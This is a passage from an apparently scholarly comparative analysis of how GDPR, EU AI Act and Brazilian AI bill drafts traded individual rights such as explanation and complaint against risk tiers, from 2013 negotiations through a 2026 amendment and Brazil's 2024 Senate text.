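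The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), dated 26 September, contains neither change. Belgium, the Czech Republic and Estonia had proposed exempting companies with a data protection officer, but the text instead requires the company to ask the officer for advice. It also leaves out the ban on starting processing, since most governments had opposed it in July. The authority would give written advice within six weeks, or twelve in complex cases, and could use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing. Slovakia doubted that authorities could deal with every consultation, which gives some further support to the capacity explanation.

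In January 2013 the Irish Presidency deleted a duty to ask the people affected for their views, agreeing with Belgium and France that it was impractical. The duty had returned by October 2014, despite French and Czech objections, but the final Regulation applies it only "where appropriate".

### A brief attempt at three levels

The GDPR negotiations came closest to producing a tiered law in the summer of 2014. Germany, Spain, Hungary, the Netherlands, Portugal, Finland and Romania wanted the text to define risk in more detail. Ireland and the Commission warned against "cataloguing" types of risk, arguing that any definition would become outdated.

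In its note of 1 August, another Council of the European Union document titled *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Italian Presidency sided with the seven and proposed three levels of risk. Ordinary risk would shape the general duties, a "high degree of risk" would trigger an impact assessment, and a "very high" degree would trigger breach notification and consultation with the authority. Some governments also wanted to define low risk, but most did not. Eight weeks later the highest level was gone, and "high risk" was the single threshold for notification, assessment and consultation.

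The Netherlands did more than any other named government to promote these distinctions. In January 2013 it asked whether the law could sort processing into classes by risk, and in 2014 it proposed the word "high". A government can ask for risk classes without wanting weaker control. The Netherlands, for example, also wanted the strictest rule for the riskiest processing, which would require a company to get the authority's permission and not just its advice. France also wanted authorities to make binding decisions, but few governments supported the Dutch plan.

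The Italian Presidency's draft, sent to ministers on 3 October and also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2014), gives the same motive as in 2012, reducing costs by "sharpening the risk-based approach". Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom still did not believe the Commission's figures. Ministers accepted the chapter as a provisional position. According to the European Parliament's official summary, they did so on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Partial general approach reached on data protection*, only the United Kingdom and Finland did not join, and the United Kingdom objected to provisional agreements as such.

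The understanding mattered because some duties later became heavier. The October draft made the data protection officer optional unless EU or national law required one. The final Regulation requires an officer for public authorities and for organisations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data. These criteria are partly based on risk, but the duty is heavier than the one the ministers had accepted.

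### The chapter on individual rights

The March 2013 report acknowledged that the Presidency had also tried to "inject elements" of the risk-based approach into the chapter on rights. The redrafted wording changed how people would exercise their rights to information and access, but it did not make either right depend on the level of risk. This was a smaller shift from rights to risk than the quoted phrase suggests.

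Several changes favoured companies:

- A company could refuse requests that were unfounded or "manifestly excessive", although it had to prove that they were.
- It could take up to three months to answer a complex request, where the normal limit was one month.
- People could ask for access to their data only "at reasonable intervals", a phrase from the 1995 directive that six governments wanted to bring back.
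- A company that refused a request no longer had to mention that the person could go to court.

Other decisions favoured individuals. Five governments (the Czech Republic, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and the United Kingdom) wanted to let companies charge a small fee for access, but the Presidency kept it free. At the request of Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland, it also added a right to learn the "logic involved" in automated processing where the rule on automated decisions applied. That right may help a rejected job applicant more than a faster reply would.

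The Netherlands wanted the duty to inform people to distinguish low-risk from high-risk processing. It also proposed that companies consider risk and cost when deciding how to communicate with people. Both ideas appear in footnotes, but neither entered the articles. The final Regulation contains rights of access, correction, erasure, objection and data portability, as well as the right concerning automated decisions. A company cannot refuse a request simply because its processing is low-risk. Some of these rights have exceptions, but these depend on matters such as freedom of expression or legal duties.

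The preamble to the draft of 27 March 2013 describes data protection as "not an absolute right" and calls for balancing it against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. This passage is less damaging than it looks, because the Presidency had only moved an existing paragraph up from the end of the preamble. According to a footnote, it did so to emphasise the importance of fundamental rights.

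### EDRi's objection and the authorities' position

In September 2014, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, criticised the governments' comments on risk. *Risk-based approach to data protection*, written for EDRi by a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, argued that privacy is a fundamental right and that measuring it by risk assessment misunderstands it. It said that risk assessment works when an organisation studies dangers to its own operations, but that a company holding other people's data cannot know what dangers each of them faces, and that a large dataset is not always a greater threat than a small, very specific one. EDRi was also "shocked" by Germany, which had made as many comments as all the other governments together, and suspected the German government of trying to delay and weaken the reform.

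The EU's data protection authorities set out their position four months before EDRi did, in the Article 29 Working Party's statement of 30 May. Falque-Pierrotin (2014), the Working Party's chairwoman, sent the statement to the US State Department that June. The authorities held that rights stay "just as strong" at low risk and that only compliance work varies. They also tried to stop companies from defining risk narrowly. They counted effects on society, such as a loss of trust, as well as damage to individuals, and said that a company's own legitimate interests have no place in assessing the risk to others. They expected to challenge companies' assessments as part of enforcement.

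The authorities' description fits the drafts' chapter on rights better than EDRi's does. The articles on access and information do not create the system EDRi feared, which would categorise people's rights and make decisions on that basis. EU courts regularly allow proportionate limits on fundamental rights, so EDRi was also wrong to claim that no law may limit them by degrees. However, weighing one right against another is different from asking how likely harm is.

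EDRi's point about knowledge is harder to answer, and it matters most for breaches. The authorities classed breach notification as a compliance tool, and so as something that may vary with risk. To the person concerned, it looks more like a right to know. A leaked list of home addresses may be a nuisance to most people on it and a serious danger to someone hiding from a violent former partner. The company that lost the list decides whether the risk is high enough to warn them, and it probably doesn't know about the partner. An authority can overrule the company, but only once it has heard of the breach. The final Regulation helps by setting a lower threshold for reporting breaches to authorities than to the people affected, so an authority may learn of cases that they don't.

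The governments did not follow the authorities on everything. The Working Party held that every organisation should document its processing to some extent. The October 2014 draft exempted organisations with fewer than 250 staff unless their processing was likely to result in a high risk, which brought company size back as a criterion after two years of criticism. The final exemption is narrower, and organisations lose it if their processing is likely to result in any risk, is more than occasional or involves sensitive data. The authorities were defending a duty that would create more records for them to inspect, which is not what the capacity explanation predicts.

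EDRi also called it incoherent to treat children's data as more sensitive than their parents', but it lost on this point. *The Concept of "Risk" in the GDPR* (Efroni, Mischau and colleagues, 2019) lists the Regulation's references to risk, including a passage that gives children specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks.

### Answers to the three questions

Negotiators kept all the main rights but adjusted deadlines and grounds for refusal. They also added to the access provisions a right to know the logic behind automated decisions. The clearest loss for individuals was outside the chapter on rights, where negotiators raised the threshold for telling people about a data breach.

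The GDPR scales duties to the likelihood and severity of harm much more thoroughly than the 2012 proposal did. Its general responsibility clause, security rules and rules on designing systems to protect data all refer to risk. This change is easier to date than the others because it followed an explicit instruction from ministers.

The Regulation fixes its risk tiers only in part. For most processing, the company judges whether the risk is high, and the authority can contest that judgement. But the Regulation also lists cases that always require an impact assessment, including large-scale monitoring of public places and systematic profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people. Authorities must publish their own lists of such cases, and may also list processing that needs no assessment. An employer whose software profiles every applicant and rejects most of them is probably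 covered by the statutory list, and so cannot avoid the assessment by arguing that its tool is safe. To that extent the list is a tier, but it triggers only an assessment and perhaps a consultation, while the AI Act's high-risk class brings a whole set of technical duties. The applicant's right to contest the decision does not depend on the list.

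## Drafts of the EU AI Act, 2017 to 2026

The GDPR negotiations began with a bill full of individual rights, but the bill that opened the AI Act negotiations in 2021 gave people affected by AI no new rights and already sorted systems into risk tiers. The shift from rights to tiers had happened between 2017 and 2021, in resolutions, expert advice and consultation papers. During the formal negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council narrowed the high-risk tier but also added rights. The added rights don't fit the usual account, in which negotiation turns rights into tiers.

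### Before the bill

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament, which cannot introduce EU legislation itself, asked the Commission to propose a law on robots. Its resolution dealt mostly with who should pay for the damage that robots cause, and became known for suggesting that the most advanced ones might someday have legal status as "electronic persons". It also contained a principle of transparency, that whenever AI contributes to a decision that substantially affects someone's life, it should be possible to give the reasons. This would cover a rejected job applicant however risky the software was, but the resolution made nobody responsible for giving the reasons, and the applicant could not demand them. The resolution used the language of risk as well as rights, discussing a "risk management" form of liability that would fall on whoever was best placed to reduce the danger.

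In 2015 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, set up an advisory group on digital ethics. In its 2018 report, the group rejected ethical checklists and wanted designers to consider human values case by case. In *The AI Act*, a chapter on the drafts as they stood in September 2023, the law professor Mantelero (2025) regrets that the Commission's next initiative largely neglected this method.

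That initiative was a group of 52 experts, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines start from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter, derive four principles from them (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turn these into seven requirements for developers. They are not binding. In 2020 the group converted them into a self-assessment questionnaire for companies. Mantelero finds only four questions in it about AI's effects on society.

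The group also argued about "red lines", uses of AI that it would declare unacceptable. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group who had helped to draft them, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had been working on a list that included autonomous weapons and social scoring. By his account, the chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked whether the group could drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and members from industry then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger, who was a party to the dispute, called the result "ethics washing". The public versions don't show whether industry members softened the text, because any softening happened before the draft of December 2018, which already used the milder heading and acknowledged that members disagreed about the section.

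In June 2019 the same experts recommended risk-based regulation to the Commission and governments. Rules would become stricter as the likelihood and impact of harm increased, with precautionary measures for unacceptable risks. The experts also called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, so one of the disputed red lines returned two months later as policy advice.

In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body to the federal government with members from universities, data protection authorities, consumer groups and industry, proposed an EU regulation on algorithms with five levels:

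- **Level 1**, little or no potential for harm: no special rules.
- **Level 2**, some potential for harm: duties of transparency, a published risk assessment and later checks.
- **Level 3**, regular or significant potential for harm: possibly also official approval before use.
- **Level 4**, serious potential for harm: possibly also continuous supervision, with a live connection to the authority.
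- **Level 5**, unacceptable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

The German commission set its risk levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. Its scheme would have been stricter than the AI Act in some respects. The commission wanted the option of official approval from the third level upwards, where the Act mostly relies on providers' own checks. It also thought that people should receive an individual explanation of a decision in some cases. The proposal combined tiers with strong duties, and the commission had no bill to negotiate.

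The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had only two levels, high-risk and not high-risk. Classification depended on both sector and use. Healthcare, transport and energy were examples of risky sectors, but a hospital's appointment system would normally fall outside the high-risk class because booking appointments is not a risky use. Applications outside that class would be subject to existing law, and their providers could opt for a voluntary label.

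Parliament also adopted a risk-tiered structure before any bill existed. In October 2020 it sent the Commission a complete draft regulation on the ethics of AI, with lists of high-risk sectors and uses. The draft gave people a right to seek redress, but only for harm from high-risk technologies. Mantelero counts Parliament's first draft of 2020 among the broader, ethics-centred alternatives that the EU abandoned. In the version Parliament adopted, though, the main duties already applied only to high-risk technologies.

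The Commission published its own bill in April 2021. The bill banned some practices, put its main duties on high-risk systems, required disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and left the rest to voluntary codes. It dropped the White Paper's sector test, so a listed use was enough to make a system high-risk. The Commission had considered imposing requirements on every AI system regardless of risk, but preferred the tiered option as more proportionate. It left out any right to an explanation because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrongful decisions, according to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. It expected technical records to help people use existing remedies when those safeguards failed.

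By then the expert group, the German commission, the European Commission and Parliament had all proposed some version of risk-based law, and none of them had done so to settle a deadlock. This makes it less likely that the AI Act has tiers because they are easier to negotiate, unless someone finds evidence that officials chose them in anticipation of a fight. The bill's resemblance to EU product-safety law suggests that officials copied the tiers from there instead.

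*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, also by Mantelero, suggests that legislators turned to risk because the rights and values in the ethics guidelines had never been enforceable, a reason that none of the four explanations quite covers. The article describes ethical principles as too vague to guide developers and too weak to restrain companies, and cites Clearview AI and OpenAI as firms that broke both the principles and existing laws. Risk management at least requires checks before a product reaches the market.

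### What the Council and Parliament changed

The Council agreed its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two then negotiated with the Commission and reached a deal in December 2023. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three institutions' texts side by side as they stood during the closing talks. The table follows four provisions through the drafts and the 2026 amendment.

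| Provision | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for listed systems | None | Exempt if the output is "purely accessory" | High-risk only if there is a significant risk of harm; authority reviews claims | Four grounds for exemption; provider decides and registers | Same grounds, shorter public entry |
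| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None | Nearly all users of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | May refer to a data protection assessment |
| Complaint to an authority | None | Any person | Affected people, with a right to go to court against the authority | Any person, with no matching right to go to court | Unchanged |
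| Explanation of a decision | None | None | High-risk systems, including the input data | Most listed high-risk systems, without the input data | Unchanged |

The Commission's bill classed every system used for a purpose listed in Annex III as high-risk. The list's broad descriptions could cover harmless software, such as Mantelero's example of an examination system that automates part of the marking without creating a high risk. The Council therefore added a filter, which Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes as a supplementary layer of classification. A system would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk. A Council of the EU working paper from 2022 would have given the Commission a year after the law took effect to define "purely accessory".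 The law firm considered the Council's text broadly friendlier to business, and BusinessEurope (2022), an employers' federation, praised its high-risk classification.

Parliament accepted a filter for listed systems but wanted national authorities to check how companies applied it. Its amendments, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), required a company that considered its listed system harmless to send the national authority a reasoned notification. The authority then had three months to object. Mantelero expected this procedure to be cumbersome and to leave plenty of room for litigation.

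The negotiators kept the filter for listed systems and dropped the prior review. *Article 6*, the classification rules published by the European Commission, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, records its reasons, which an authority can later request, and enters the system in a public EU database.

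A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. This means the filter can't exempt software that scores job applicants, but it probably can exempt a program that merely puts CVs into a common format. So the filter weakens protection for applicants less than its wording suggests. It matters more in fields where software checks documents or prepares files for an official, and where the person concerned can't easily tell how much the official relied on the software.

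Parliament's version of the impact assessment applied to nearly everyone who used a high-risk system. A private employer would have had to describe whom its hiring software might affect, identify the likely harm to their rights and draw up a plan to reduce it. Without a plan, it could not have used the software. It would also have had to notify the authority and seek the views of bodies representing the people affected. The final negotiations kept the assessment Parliament had added, but dropped most of these requirements and narrowed who had to comply. Under *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit and for life and health insurance. A public hospital must assess its hiring software, but an ordinary private employer need not.

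**Complaints.** The Council was the first of the three institutions to include a complaint provision, so not every addition came from Parliament. This is a little surprising, since the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), describes the aim as safe systems that respect existing law on fundamental rights. The final provision, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), allows any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act to complain, even if they have not suffered harm and the system is not high-risk.

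Article 85, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, comes closest in the Act to a rights-based rule, but it gives complainants little. The authority must take a complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. Parliament also wanted a right to go to court against the authority, as the GDPR allows, but the negotiators left it out.

The two changes to the high-risk tier and the two additions of rights happened in the same talks. Nothing in the drafts shows that Parliament accepted the filter in return for Article 85 or Article 86, but trilogues leave few records of such trades. The filter does look like a product of bargaining, because it arrived late, it concerned a threshold, and the final version is halfway between the institutions' positions.

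### A right that depends on a tier

European Commission's *Article 86*, the official text, gives a person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The person can demand them from the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system. Four conditions apply:

1. The deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
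2. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
3. The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. No other EU law already provides the same right.

A person's right therefore depends on how the software is classified. Suppose two people lose a benefit after officials consult different programs, one high-risk and the other exempt under the filter. Only the first person can use Article 86. The provider classified each program before selling it, without involving either person. AlgoSoc worries that providers will use the filter's exceptions too freely, but considers the exceptions essential to spare organisations unnecessary work.

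The final Act also gives people a weaker right to an explanation than Parliament proposed. Parliament's 2023 amendments covered all high-risk systems, including those in regulated products, and would have entitled people to know the input data. That could have helped a job applicant discover, for example, that the software had the wrong dates of employment.

Because of the condition about other EU law, Article 86 supplements the GDPR. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what a bank does. This widened Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to information that goes with it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court confirmed that this information must amount to an understandable explanation. Even before that judgment, AlgoSoc thought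 the overlap limited the value of Article 86.

Article 86 still covers cases that the GDPR misses. It applies even where software only advises, such as when a recruiter weighs a ranking before rejecting someone. It can also apply where an organisation uses no personal data, as with some software that schedules workers. The affected person can ask the employer directly for an explanation, without going to court.

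The negotiators added a right in Article 86 but tied it to the existing high-risk class, so the article is both rights-based and risk-based. Lawmakers can therefore take the right away from a group of people without amending Article 86, by shortening Annex III or widening the filter.

### Fundamental rights in the code of practice

Bargaining continued after the Act became law in August 2024, partly over general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act imposes basic duties on providers of these models and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health, safety and security.

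The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission appointed independent experts to write it. Their first draft, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the same list of systemic risks as cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies that signed the code to assess four risks in every case: weapons of that kind, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a separate list that companies could consider. The final code, in July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks but partly reversed the change by requiring companies to take fundamental rights into account when they looked for other risks.

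The shorter list can reasonably be defended. The Act's definition covers risks specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate in hiring as much as a large, new one. On that view, the rules for high-risk uses should deal with discrimination. But in 2025 these rules did not yet apply, and the Commission was about to propose delaying them.

### The 2026 amendment

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package amending several laws at once. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026. On 16 June Parliament replaced its March amendments with the agreed text, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation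 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed the August deadline.

Duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission attributed the postponement to delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of technical standards and guidance. The Commission was responsible for some of the missing guidance. The Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) did not come out for comment until May.

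The amendment does not change Articles 85 and 86, which have both applied since 2 August 2026. But it postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them. A rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 today would be relying on a category that does not yet have legal effect, and might not know that any software was involved. It is hard to see how the right could work before December 2027.

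Some applicants may have to wait longer, because the Act applies to systems already on the market by then only after a significant change in design. According to the preamble, the exemption follows the type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product without meeting the duties. Read literally, the exemption would also free the employer that uses the product from its duties, including the duty to explain, though a court might disagree. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

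*The AI Omnibus* is a joint paper by nine organisations, including Access Now, Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. In it, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the delay rewards companies for selling systems before the deadline. It also objects to how the Commission prepared the proposal, with a "reality check" dominated by industry and no proper impact assessment. The paper is a campaign document that urged Parliament to reject the whole package, but it records what survived as well as what did not:

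- The Commission wanted to abolish public registration for companies that use the filter. The final text keeps it but no longer requires them to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.
- Impact assessments under Article 27 remain. Organisations may now refer to the relevant parts of an assessment they have already made under the GDPR. EDRi fears that some will treat this as a replacement, although data protection assessments tend to concentrate on security.
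- Firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million gain some of the concessions for small businesses, such as simpler technical documents. EDRi objects, as many governments did in the GDPR talks, to using company size as a stand-in for risk.
- More organisations may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. EDRi sees a threat to privacy. The regulation's preamble points out that bias in other systems can also keep people from public services, so two rights are in conflict here.

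The amendment also added to the tier of banned practices. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers break the rule if that is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and they have not taken adequate precautions. Users break it if they set out to make such material. EDRi accepts that the harm is real but thinks that legislators rushed the bans and should have used the Act's regular review procedure. The preamble justifies the bans on grounds of dignity and private life, and victims can complain under Article 85. But the Act gives them no new claim against the company, so they still depend on other laws for compensation or removal of the images.

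The same package delayed duties, weakened a disclosure rule, kept an assessment that businesses wanted to remove and newly banned two practices. None of these measures turned a named right into a risk tier. Most of the bargaining was about the high-risk class, as one would expect if lists and dates are easy to trade. Industry pressure also played a part, especially in moving AI in machinery from the Act's main regime to separate machinery law.

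### Why the Commission chose tiers

If the tiers came from the Commission, its motives matter more than the later bargaining. Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, draws on documents and expert interviews to argue that talk of risk helped the Commission build a European market. AI was an unclear, disputed field, and risk categories divided it into parts that officials could handle separately. Banning a few uses and promising tight control of others let the Commission advertise the rest as trustworthy European technology. Paul finds two familiar accounts of risk-based regulation insufficient, one treating it as a rational way to solve problems (close to the capacity explanation) and the other as a way for organisations to gain legitimacy.

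The European Commission, which is responsible for the single market, proposed the risk tiers before governments had a text to negotiate. The subtitle of its White Paper refers to "excellence and trust". The 2026 regulation rests on the EU's power to harmonise market rules, and its preamble mentions the internal market and the uptake of AI before fundamental rights.

But the EU can harmonise a market without risk tiers. The GDPR did so, and became a European trademark, with rights that apply at every level of risk. Paul's account better explains why the Commission wanted a reputation for trustworthy AI than why it left out rights that could have added to that reputation. The delay of 2026 also fits the account poorly. A Commission concerned above all with its trademark would hesitate to postpone the duties on which the trademark depends, although it may have come to value lower costs more.

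Mantelero calls the Act a "realpolitik compromise" and gives two reasons for it. The first is that lawmakers have historically tolerated new industries in return for expected benefits, then imposed stricter rules as the industries matured. Legislators did not make liability strict for exploding steam engines and defective goods from early factories until safety measures were cheaper, and American and European lawmakers later protected internet providers from liability in much the same way. The second reason is Europe's weak position. Foreign companies dominate AI, the EU has limited money to invest, and regulation is its main means of influence, so it had to avoid rules that would discourage its own firms.

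The chapter mostly argues that the Commission's design was itself a compromise between protecting rights and promoting industry. This explanation doesn't depend on a deadlock between Parliament and the Council, so it fits the early date of the tiers. It also explains why Parliament could add an impact assessment without changing the basic structure. The chapter's comparison with the GDPR is weaker. It claims that the GDPR keeps processing off the market when a high risk remains, whereas the AI Act accepts some remaining risk. But under the GDPR the company must consult the authority, which need not ban the processing. The chapter is more convincing when it contrasts the GDPR, under which companies judge risk themselves, with the AI Act's closed list, which may miss new dangers.

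Mantelero's history also implies that protection will grow as the industry matures. The evidence so far is mixed. Two years after the Act became law, an amendment postponed its main duties and reduced what companies must publish, but also banned two practices. Data protection law took decades to develop, so an amendment this early is weak evidence against the prediction.

Mei and Sag reject the assumption, shared by both accounts, that Europe had a commitment to rights which it then gave up for something else. They regard EU digital law as risk management in the language of rights, and they trace the EU's concern with stability to its members' long history of conflict. They argue mainly against the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* contrasts a rights-driven EU with a market-driven United States and a state-driven China. If they are right, the risk tiers of 2021 need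 no special explanation.

The early documents cast doubt on the usual account, in which the EU began with a rights-based proposal that became risk-tiered in negotiation. The 2017 resolution was about liability, the 2019 guidelines were voluntary, and Parliament's 2020 draft reserved redress for high-risk technologies. None of them was a bill that started with enforceable rights for everyone and later lost them. The only AI proposals that would have given everyone such rights came from campaigners such as Access Now, and the Commission did not adopt them.

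The later drafts are harder for Mei and Sag to explain. A government interested only in stability had little reason to let individuals demand explanations, and the Commission had argued that testing and oversight would make such a right unnecessary. Parliament added it anyway. Mei and Sag can reply that Article 86 is itself a risk-management tool, since complaints and explanations reveal errors. That may well be true, but the same could be said of almost any right in any statute. The drafts do support a narrower version of their claim, that the EU's AI legislation started as risk regulation and the rights came later, mostly through Parliament and mostly inside the high-risk tier.

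## Draft laws and policies in Brazil and the United States

A 2023 bill in Brazil's Senate gave everyone affected by an AI system the right to an explanation, whatever the system's level of risk. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 gives that right only to people affected by high-risk systems. This fits the usual account better than anything in the EU's drafts, but the Brazilian bill had risk tiers from the start, and the senators moved rights into them. In the United States, federal policy also went from general principles to classes of AI use, but White House officials made that change themselves, with no bill under negotiation.

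### Brazil's first bills

The first Brazilian AI bill to get far in Congress was mostly a list of principles. The deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it as Bill 21 in 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a version in September 2021. It left regulation to the authorities in each sector, which were to intervene in proportion to concrete risks, but it set no risk tiers.

A committee of jurists then wrote a fuller text for the Senate. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling, *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023), the committee studied how other countries regulated AI and published a report of more than 900 pages on 1 December 2022. The committee's draft law combined a list of high-risk systems and outright bans with rights that people would hold regardless of a system's risk class.

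Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector asked for a law of principles with no risk regulation. Both write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group that helped draft the jurists' text. The group argued in Senate hearings that a law without specific rules for high and excessive risks would be ineffective. So in Brazil rights advocates supported tiers and many companies opposed them, the reverse of what the lobbying explanation predicts.

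Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the jurists' text as Bill 2338 in May 2023. Article 5 of Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023) gives affected people six rights:

- information, before they use a system, about what it does and who operates it;
- an explanation of its decisions, predictions and recommendations;
- the chance to contest decisions that have legal effects or significantly affect their interests;
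- human involvement in decisions;
- equal treatment and the correction of discriminatory bias;
- privacy and data protection.

The right to an explanation is the purest rights-based rule among these. It has no threshold of any kind, and the organisation must answer within 15 days, with one extension of the same length. Contesting a decision and asking for human review depend on how seriously the decision affects the person, much as in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Brazilian version is wider, though, because it covers recommendations as well as decisions. A job applicant could ask for human review even if a recruiter had weighed the software's ranking before rejecting them. (Covington & Burling's summary limits human intervention to decisions made solely by AI, but the bill has no such limit.)

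The next chapter of the same bill sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. It would ban some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and lists 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and medical applications. Every provider would have to assess a system's risk before putting it on the market.

### The amendment that removed the rights

On 27 November 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing the whole text. His version removed the rights of affected people and set new criteria for judging risk by probability and negative impact, according to *Amendment*, a note from the Brazilian law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados. But it would have required developers to notify the authority when they started work on a system, share their assessments with it and put watermarks on AI-generated content.

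Pontes's amendment is the best Brazilian example of the usual account, and writers can easily mistake it for the bill itself. But it was one senator's proposal, and the committee never adopted it as its text. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur who drafted the committee's version, accepted parts of the amendment and kept a chapter on rights.

### Rights that now depend on the high-risk class

Gomes produced at least six versions between June and December 2024. The Senate passed the last one on 10 December with one wording change, in Article 44. The table compares that version with the two texts of 2023.

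| Provision | Bill 2338, May 2023 | Pontes's amendment, November 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI is involved | Everyone affected, with details of the system | None | Everyone affected, with fewer details |
| Non-discrimination, privacy and data protection | Everyone affected | None | Everyone affected |
| Explanation | Everyone affected, within 15 days | None | High-risk systems only, within a reasonable time |
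| Contesting a decision | Decisions with legal or significant effects | None | High-risk systems only |
| Human review | Decisions with legal or significant effects | None | High-risk systems only |
| First risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | New criteria | Voluntary |

Gomes explained several of these changes in *Complementação de Voto*, his report of 28 November 2024. He removed the general right to "human determination" because the rights to explanation, contestation and review already covered it for high-risk systems. He also stopped using "relevant legal effects" as a criterion for stronger rights and duties. He wanted to reinforce "asymmetric" regulation based on risk and give companies more legal certainty.

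The second change had the greater effect on who can use the rights. A person now has them only if the software is in the high-risk class, as with the AI Act's right to an explanation. That is more predictable for companies, as Gomes wanted. The definition of "relevant legal effects" is still in Article 4, but the chapter on rights no longer uses it.

The rights of people affected by high-risk systems also became weaker. The 2023 bill specified what an explanation had to contain, including the data, the criteria and how much the software had contributed to the decision. The 2024 text requires only "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, protects trade secrets and lets the authority set deadlines. The 2023 bill excused companies from human review only where it was provably impossible. Under the 2024 text, the right to review depends on context, risk and the state of the technology,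 and companies need not provide human oversight if it would take disproportionate effort.

Gomes was less consistent about the first risk assessment. He rejected an amendment to delete it, citing its importance for classifying systems, but made it voluntary in the same report. This change matters more once people's rights depend on a system's risk class. A listed system is high-risk even if no one has assessed it, but a person who asks for an explanation may face a company that has never checked whether its system is high-risk.

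### Changes to the high-risk list

The 2023 bill did not list social media algorithms as high-risk. Gomes's substitutes of mid-2024 added systems that recommend content on large platforms, and the December text removed them. Article 77 of that text leaves rules on AI in content moderation and recommendation to a separate law. In late November, Gomes had added freedom of expression to the criteria authorities could use to class further systems as high-risk. Within a week he deleted it, along with information integrity, the democratic process and political pluralism. He cited freedom of expression, a fundamental right, as a reason for a shorter high-risk list.

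According to Zanatta and Rielli's summary, the committee's text also removed credit scoring from the list of high-risk uses, which now has 12 entries. The entry on essential public and private services might still cover some loans, but a borrower would have to persuade an authority or a court that it does. Other entries became narrower. Medical systems now count as high-risk only if they help with diagnosis or procedures and pose significant risks, and biometric systems only if their purpose is to recognise emotions.

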